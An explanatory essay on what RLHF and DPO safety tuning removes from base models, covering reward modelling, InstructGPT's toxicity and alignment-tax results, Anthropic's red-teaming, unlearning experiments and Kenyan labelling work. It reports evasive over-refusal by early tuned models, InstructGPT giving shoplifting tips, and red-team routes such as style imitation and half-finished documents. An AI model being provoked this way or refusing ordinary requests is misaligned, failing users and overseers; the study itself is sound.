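# Human-feedback safety tuning of language models: what it removes from a base model and what it leaves behind

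## How a base model becomes a chatbot, and what would count as removal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Companies build chatbots from such networks in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The version they release is called the tuned model. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and further training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely.

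Given a suitable opening, a base model will write racist abuse, threats or instructions for a crime, while the tuned version mostly will not. Tuning may have removed the ability to produce such text, or the model may have stopped producing it while keeping everything it needs to do so. The two cases look alike from the outside. To tell them apart, we need to know something about what each stage of training does and be careful about what counts as evidence.

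### What pretraining produces

During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that this penalty would have been slightly smaller. The calculation does not depend on whether the text is true, kind or legal. If a forum post is full of slurs, a network that rates the next slur less likely than the post warrants incurs a higher penalty. Pretraining therefore makes a model good at continuing hateful text as well as recipes, to the extent that the training text contains both.

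A base model continues the text it is given rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to other topics, including the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives Bush's name and terms of office and stops. In lecture slides, Lambert calls the base model "a glorified autocomplete" and says it is usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

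Early tests showed that a base model needs little prompting to produce toxic text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a dataset of 100,000 sentence openings from English web text, each scored by Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. Several pretrained models of the time produced highly toxic text even from openings that the classifier rated harmless, and the corpora used to train such models contained a fair amount of abuse. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on its model of that name, describes a test with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompt, and even after a mild prompt at least one of the 25 was very likely to be rated toxic. Both results depend on one classifier's scores, but they fit what one would expect from a system whose only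 task is to continue the text it is given.

Developers do not necessarily want to erase the bad material. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, and that a model should be aware of a misconception held by half the population without asserting it in half its answers. On this view, tuning selects some behaviour from the model's much wider knowledge and is meant to leave the rest in place.

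The two stages have also become less distinct than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions as well as the final models. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion more, deliberately mixing in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. They call a model a base model only after this stage. Comparing a recent base model with its tuned version may therefore understate what the whole process changed, because the base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

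### From continuing text to answering

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example conversations, each a request with a good reply, and train the base model on them with the same next-token penalty as before. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta applied the penalty only to the tokens of the reply, so the model was trained to write answers and not users' questions. Safety examples can be a small share of the collection. In the mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's ordinary chat model, about 110,000 of 2.15 million examples (roughly 5%) come from three safety datasets.

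SFT gives the model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid, so developers also train it on comparisons between replies. In Meta's procedure, a reviewer (a person whose labels, rankings or ratings of text are used to train a model) holds a conversation with the system and at each turn sees two replies from two different models. The reviewer marks one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other, and may then edit the preferred reply to improve it. Meta discarded pairs whose replies were rated nearly equal.

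To turn such choices into a score, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests. Each reply has a hidden score r, and the chance that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, which serves as a response's score. Developers fit these scores to the reviewers' choices by minimising −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over all pairs, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The predicted probability that a reviewer will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a response that leads by one point, and 98% for one that leads by four. The quality of the reviewers' judgements limits how good the fit can be. In OpenAI's InstructGPT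 project, the template for much later work, reviewers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the SFT model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely. Zhou, in an O'Reilly series on post-training, describes SFT as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning by experiment and feedback. Lambert adds that SFT corrects the model token by token towards one given answer, while RLHF scores the whole reply and also makes low-scoring replies less likely. This second distinction matters more for harmful text.

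Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same goal but uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies, raising the probability of the better reply and lowering that of the worse one relative to the starting model. "Preference tuning" is a convenient name for RLHF, DPO and their relatives.

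People still call many models "RLHF models" even though their developers used another method for this step. Llama 3.1, for example, went through six rounds of SFT followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power at large scale and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta used the reviewers' judgements in SFT as well. It trained a reward model on them, generated typically 10 to 30 replies per prompt, and kept the highest-scoring reply as an SFT example. A model can therefore learn from human preferences during SFT, even though that stage looks like plain imitation.

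The name "human feedback" fits Olmo 3 even less well. Its developers used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which programs checked mathematics, code and instruction-following, while another language model scored open-ended chat. For many of the DPO pairs, no person compared the two replies. The developers took the preferred reply from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, and assumed that the larger model's reply was better. For the Instruct models, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Any preferences Olmo 3 learned at this stage came directly from other models and only indirectly from people.

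The benefit of DPO seems to come from the contrast between the two replies. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a development version more SFT on the preferred replies alone, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they ran DPO on the same replies paired with the bad ones, the score rose to 72.9. DPO did not bring a similar gain in safety for the 32B Instruct model, which scored 92.1 on the developers' safety tests after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end of training. Any safety gain over its base model had therefore come by the end of SFT. This is not a general rule, since the score of the 7B Think model, a version for step-by-step reasoning, rose slightly at every stage. The order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning is now common, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes the three as the typical parts of a modern recipe.

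### The objective and its ideal solution

The classical RLHF objective has two terms. Training should maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The reference model is the one preference tuning starts from, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from it. It is the average, over texts the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites several experiments in which models trained on reward alone became repetitive and less fluent. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and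 that the penalty keeps the tuned model writing such text.

With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact best solution. For a prompt x and an output y it is

tuned(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The proof is short. For each prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution just given. Training cannot change the first part, and the second is smallest, namely zero, when the two distributions coincide. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

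DPO comes out of the same formula turned around. Solving it for the reward gives r = β log(tuned / reference) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward Z(x) cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. What remains is a penalty that a developer can compute directly from the two models' probabilities for each pair:

−log σ( β log(tuned(better) / reference(better)) − β log(tuned(worse) / reference(worse)) )

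In a small example, the ideal solution makes a harmful continuation rare but still possible. The example ignores SFT and uses the base model as the reference. For one prompt, the base model gives a harmful continuation probability 0.20 and a safe one 0.80, and the harmful one scores four points lower. The formula multiplies the odds of harm, one to four, by exp(−4/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 0.018, and the probability of the harmful continuation falls to roughly 0.5%. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 1 in 12,000. At that rate, a service that handled twelve million such prompts would still produce the harmful continuation about a thousand times.

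Suppose instead that the user pastes in a document that has already begun the harmful text, so the base model would continue it with probability 0.99, and that the gap in reward is still four points.

| β | Harmful continuation, base probability 0.20 | Harmful continuation, base probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.5% | about 64% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 12,000 | about 3% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |

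At β = 1, even a perfectly tuned model completes the document in nearly two out of three cases. Tuning multiplies the base model's odds, and GLaM's results show how strongly a prompt can change those odds.

The formula also implies that two outputs with the same score keep exactly the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Tuning therefore does not suppress what reviewers overlook, such as a slur in a form that nobody recognised or a bias that nobody was looking for. Harmful outputs that score equally badly become rare, but their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the reference model.

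None of these probabilities reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. But a non-zero probability is not a sign of retained knowledge. Networks of this kind give every token some positive probability by construction, so even a model that has never met a particular recipe assigns a minute probability to its exact wording. A target can include zeros, and Korbak and colleagues mention one that multiplies the probability of every text containing a curse by zero and leaves the rest alone, but RLHF uses a different target. At β = 0.1, the value Meta chose for DPO on Llama 3, the leftover in the first column is one in a billion billion. If a model tuned at that setting produces harmful text once in a thousand tries, the ideal formula cannot explain it.

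The explanation has to lie in the many ways real training differs from the formula. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a target that misstates what people want and training that fails to reach the target. Reward models approximate human judgement imperfectly, and language models can learn to exploit their errors. Training also covers a finite set of prompts and then stops. The KL penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL term often changes little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a certain distance. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the term from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, following what they call common practice, and found no instability, so the formula does not describe the goal of that stage. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in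 RLHF experiments.

The formula shows that optimising this objective perfectly produces a reweighted version of the starting model, in which harmful outputs are rarer by a factor that depends on the reward gap and on β. But it describes only output probabilities, and two networks can produce the same probabilities through different internal computations. The formula therefore does not show whether the mechanisms behind the rare outputs are intact, damaged or gone.

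The "superficial alignment hypothesis" of 2023, an empirical claim that resembles the formula, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use. Lambert accepts the related idea that post-training draws out what the base model can already do, but thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone can lead a base model to write out long reasoning and score better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style. The amount of training also matters. Post-training used only about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek R1, the model that made such training popular, and Lambert expects the share to keep growing. The reweighting picture may be roughly right for light tuning, which safety training often is, but that has to be checked case by case.

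### Suppression, removal and how to tell them apart

Here, suppression means that an ability or tendency is still in the model but rarely shows in its outputs. Removal means that it is gone, so getting it back takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, adds an intermediate level, at which the knowledge inside the model is weaker but not gone. It calls true forgetting in large models an open challenge.

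Four tests help show whether tuning has removed something from the model or left it in place: how the model responds to ordinary prompts, how it responds when the same subject comes up indirectly, what its activations and weights still contain, and how much further training is needed to bring back what was lost (the relearning cost).

Ordinary prompts are the easiest test to run and the one developers report most. They show whether tuning worked for typical users, but they cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because both would produce a low rate of harmful output. They can also miss rare events. A thousand harmless replies are still compatible with a true harmful rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and reliably detecting a 1-in-12,000 event takes tens of thousands of samples.

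Indirect prompts address the same subject in a form that the tuning examples probably did not cover. The request may come as a story, a translation or a half-finished document, or the model may have to make a judgement that a bias would affect, without the prompt mentioning the bias. A failure on this test is much more informative than a pass, because the return of the old behaviour shows that tuning had not removed it, while a pass may mean only that the tester did not find the right wording.

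Describing the internal test requires four terms. A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from the weights and the text it is processing. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they can be used to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A direction is a pattern in the activations that tracks a trait or topic. Researchers can measure how strongly it is present, or add or subtract it to see how the output changes.

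Probes can find information that never reaches a model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their tuned versions to distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, tuning made the answers worse. Tuning had the opposite effect when the task was to judge whether statements containing "not" were true. Probes found the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers, while the tuned versions did use it. In both tasks, tuning mainly changed the step from internal state to answer, although for the negated statements the representation of the statement also played a part, a large one in one of the four models Laubrock traced. Neither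 task concerns harmful text, but they establish that a poor or missing answer is bad evidence of missing information.

A model that reliably declines questions about explosives has to distinguish them from questions about fireworks displays, so its activations must contain some information about explosives. Refusal itself requires this information, so detecting it with a probe is little evidence of whether the model could still give the instructions. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. Internal evidence is most convincing when changing a direction in the activations or a set of weights brings back the old behaviour.

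The amount of retraining needed to recover knowledge is the measure closest to the definition of removal. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the experimenters took a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters and applied methods meant to make it forget a set of facts, until its accuracy on them was 0%. They then retrained it on a tenth or three tenths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back. The test has to use facts left out of the retraining, because correct answers about the retrained facts would not show what the model had kept. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, also finds that current methods tend to hide knowledge, and that retraining on independent facts can bring it out.

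Some results come closer to removal. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget facts on five topics, retrained it on two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model got 3 right after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Nine out of 60 is low, but without a comparison model that never learned the facts, it is hard to say how much of the rise is recovery and how much is guessing that improved with practice. A rival method designed to resist relearning did much worse in a related test, where accuracy climbed back to 58% after retraining on unrelated facts.

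That missing comparison matters even more for tendencies than for facts, because any fluent model could probably learn to be insulting from a few examples, whether or not it had been insulting before. If a tuned model becomes abusive again after brief retraining, the speed alone does not prove that the tendency survived tuning. The abuse has to return faster than it would develop in a model that never had it. A model's history can affect how it responds to retraining, and *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes a way to test for this effect. The test looks for internal differences between paired safety-tuned models that reached the same outward behaviour by different paths, then exposes both to harmful examples again to see whether they respond differently.

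A model that is slow to relearn a subject may lack the knowledge, or it may have acquired an obstacle to learning it. *DETER* (2026) reports on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge. For some models, the experimenters filtered medical text out of the training data. For others, they actively suppressed the learning of that text during pretraining. The second group was substantially harder to teach medicine afterwards, so training can evidently build resistance to a subject beyond mere ignorance of it.

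## GPT-3 and InstructGPT: the first widely used model tuned on human ratings

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a base model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Customers' software sent it text through an API, and customers often had to word that text carefully to get what they wanted. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments instead. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of tuned versions of GPT-3, the default on the API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the details. OpenAI trained the API versions on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method, so the figures below describe models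 closely related to the ones customers used.

### The contractors and the three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

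OpenAI's written instructions told reviewers that outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. While the reviewers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It left for later work the question of when a model should refuse a request. Little of the data touched on harmful material, with sensitive content appearing in 6.9% of the prompts used for the reward model and 0.9% of those used for supervised fine-tuning.

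OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors, who also wrote a good reply to each. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so there were many times more comparisons than prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. It used this reward model for all three sizes of tuned model (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) because training larger reward models was unstable. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to raise the fine-tuned model's reward scores on about 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty (β = 0.02).

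Tuning took far less compute than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI argued that tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The share of compute is weak evidence on its own, and less informative than the measurements, since a short period of training can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal.

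### Better liked, more truthful, about as toxic

Reviewers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples of following instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT in 71%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

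InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. An automatic scorer showed a rise from 25% to 69%, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated the gains. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

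The toxicity results are odder. OpenAI took 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, choosing mild and toxic ones in roughly equal measure, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Each model completed the openings under three conditions. One instruction asked for a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" continuation, another asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", and in the third condition there was no instruction. The average scores for the largest models, where higher is more toxic, were:

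| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. When it was told to be respectful, a classifier scored its toxicity about 16% lower than GPT-3's. The paper's headline claim of about 25% fewer toxic outputs also applies to this condition. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT scored 40% higher than GPT-3. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 openings and agreed with the classifier on the first two conditions, but the result for the offensive instruction comes from the classifier alone.

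So the tuning did not remove the ability to write abuse. The model failed the easiest of the four tests, so we don't need indirect prompts or retraining to show this. The tuning made abuse easier for a user to call up, but that doesn't mean it taught the model to be abusive. GPT-3's score hardly changed between conditions, which suggests that it mostly ignored the instruction and matched the tone of the opening. InstructGPT followed the instruction, and when told to be offensive it wrote very toxic text even after mild openings. Under the offensive instruction, the 1.3-billion version was barely more toxic than its untuned counterpart (0.263 against 0.250), but the 6-billion version was about twice as toxic as its counterpart (0.512 against 0.261).

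The reviewers' priorities explain this fairly well. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, an output becomes rarer only if it scores worse than the alternatives, and reviewers who put helpfulness first had little reason to mark down insults or advice that the user had asked for. In one example, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips. OpenAI conceded that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse. It also reported that sexual or violent content was rare in both models' responses to ordinary customer prompts, with no significant difference between them.

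Tuning did not reduce measured bias either. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as "he" or "she", and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two. They used entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On Winogender, a set of 120 such pairs about occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers more kinds of stereotype, the averages were 0.410 and 0.413. An instruction to be respectful made InstructGPT more lopsided on CrowS-Pairs, lowering its average to 0.243, about the entropy of a 96-to-4 split. These results show only that tuning did not make the model more even-handed, because a model that firmly preferred the less stereotyped sentence would also score as biased.

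### The alignment tax

Tuning also unintentionally made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general evaluation minus its score after safety training. If tuning reduces a model's abilities too much, developers may prefer untuned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still makes that argument, and counts the difficulty of adopting a method among its drawbacks.

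OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going. During reinforcement learning it added a third term to the objective, γ times the average log-probability that the model gave to GPT-3's original training text, with γ = 27.8. For every reply that the model wrote in reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text. The model that Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT includes this addition, and they tested a version without it. These are the scores at 175 billion parameters when the prompt included a few worked examples:

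| Test | GPT-3 | Tuned without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, comparing and counting facts in a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Strengthening the KL penalty did not have the same effect. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the old one, but only in its replies to customers' prompts. It does not directly constrain how the model handles text that never comes up in training, such as a French sentence or a census paragraph.

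Scores on DROP suggest that some of the lost abilities were hidden rather than gone. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model with supervised fine-tuning alone 15.8, and InstructGPT 15.2, almost half below GPT-3. With four example passages in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3 with the same prompt, so most of its apparent loss was in working out what the test required or what form the answer should take. The model tuned by reinforcement learning without pretraining text recovered less fully, and its scores on SQuAD and translation stayed low even with examples, so prompting alone did not restore everything. The experiments don't show whether a little retraining would have.

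The researchers recognised that mixing in pretraining text can reinforce bad patterns in that text along with good ones. The toxicity scores were about the same with and without it. On the two bias tests, however, tuning alone had lowered the entropies to 0.618 and 0.326, and adding the text returned them almost exactly to GPT-3's values.

### Anthropic's red team

InstructGPT shows what happens when reviewers reward helpfulness and mostly ignore harm. Three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described an Anthropic project in which reviewers looked for harmful responses.

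Anthropic recruited crowdworkers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose workers by spot-checking their writing, and later found that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Some workers asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies. Others did "red teaming", in which they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from there. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

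Anthropic trained some models on helpfulness data alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers could provoke the helpful-only models into harmful output far more easily. This comparison became standard at the company, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) started its own harmlessness training from a helpful-only model. Together with the InstructGPT results, the comparison suggests that harmful output falls because reviewers mark it down, and that making a model generally more polite or better at following instructions will not reduce it.

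Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Early tuned models had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame this on how they collected the data. A flat refusal scores very well on a red-team prompt and is easy to learn. And because each red-team conversation continued from the worse reply, the data contained no good example of how to handle a harmful request beyond the first turn. They had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", who would explain the problem and try to change the user's mind. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly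 fixed the evasiveness.

When asked to imitate a writing style, the tuned model was more likely to produce offensive or explicit text, as one would expect if its avoidance of such text depended on the form of the request. When completing sentences like "The CEO was a", tuned models used a gendered word less than a tenth as often as plain language models did, so a quick check might have found them unbiased. The researchers then reversed the sentence and added a clause about work to make the models use gendered words again. In this test, the tuned models' biases closely followed those of the underlying language models. The large tuned models resembled plain ones at a lower temperature, a sampling setting that makes likely words even more likely.

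### How far tuning moved the model

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of each training run, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

The reason is fairly simple. Suppose tuning changes the probability of each output y by a small amount δ(y). The average reward changes by Σ r(y) δ(y), which is proportional to the size of the change. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and cannot go below zero, so it has no first-order term and begins with a squared one, approximately ½ Σ δ(y)² / reference(y). Reward grows with the change and KL with its square. Applied to a small step, the reweighting formula for the ideal RLHF solution gives the slope as well:

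gain in reward ≈ s × √(2 × KL)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting model's own outputs. The more a model's replies vary in quality, the more there is to gain from choosing among them.

The researchers note that the curves look much like those from simply generating many replies and keeping the best. They ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses the model on a subset of what it already does, a question they call "perhaps ill-defined", and suggest that the straight part of the curve might mark where it does the latter. This fits the view of tuning as selection, but it can't settle whether anything was removed. If a model gives harmful continuations a probability of 0.20, eliminating them completely while leaving the rest in proportion produces a KL divergence of −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. Runs in this project typically stayed below 100, so a run could delete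 a behaviour outright and remain well within that range. The KL penalty didn't hold the model in place either, since its coefficient was 0.001 and the researchers suspected that they could have done without it.

### Model size, and what became of the tax

Anthropic's result on ability looked like the opposite of OpenAI's. Anthropic tuned models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense, reading and trivia. The small models got worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on every test except trivia when the prompt contained no examples, and held steady on average when it contained some. Bai and colleagues put the turning point at about 10 billion parameters and called the improvement an "alignment bonus". Programming followed the same pattern, although the tuning data contained hardly any code. But an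 untuned code model with a couple of examples in its prompt did slightly better than the tuned one, so in programming, at least, tuning seems to have made an existing skill easier to access.

Size can't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenAI's largest model was more than three times as big as Anthropic's and lost the most performance of OpenAI's models. Tuning without pretraining text lowered SQuAD scores by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion, with examples in the prompt. The choice of tests probably accounts for some of the disagreement. OpenAI's worst losses were in translation and in extracting answers from a passage, and Anthropic's main tests included neither translation nor SQuAD. OpenAI also fine-tuned on demonstrations first, which Anthropic did not do. Anthropic's small models were at a further disadvantage because nearly all the comparisons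 involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, whose writing was unlike their own.

Later experiments support the suspicion that the tax depends on which skills are tested. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tracked models through training and found that translation and reading comprehension kept falling as the reward rose, while common sense first improved and then declined. Stopping early reduced the damage but also left the reward lower. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) treats the tax as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. It reports a better trade-off when the changes from supervised fine-tuning are repeatedly blended into the RLHF updates.

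The starting model matters too. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment on two base models, and both became more truthful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.2 to 65.5, while Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. Llama's loss was small even though both models are below Anthropic's turning point of 10 billion parameters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence gives no reason to assume a loss is unavoidable. Researchers are still testing ways to avoid one. For example, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Anthropic's original 2022 comparisons on newer Llama and Qwen models.

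The term "alignment tax" now also covers losses that benchmark scores can miss. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) applies it to lost variety, measured as the share of questions for which a model's repeated answers all mean the same thing. For Qwen3 14B, this share was 1.0% before tuning and 28.5% after. For Tülu 3, whose developers used a different recipe, it was only 0.5% after tuning.

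## ChatGPT's toxicity filter and the people who label harmful text

InstructGPT would write abuse when a user asked for it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot tuned by similar methods, to the public. This time it added a second safeguard, a separate model called a detector that recognises toxic text and can stop a reply before the user sees it. A detector learns from examples that people have to read and label. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, traced that work to an office in Nairobi. The TIME investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

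### The Sama contracts

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split around three dozen workers into teams focused on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

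The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, including a bonus of about $70 a month for the explicit material. The senior workers who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama gave Perrigo a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, and Sama replied that this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. OpenAI said that pay was Sama's responsibility.

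Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have just over two minutes to read and label each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. The difference matters for the quality of the labels as well as the strain on the workers.

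All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work "torture". They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions did not help and were rare because of the pressure to keep labelling. One said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama answered that its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

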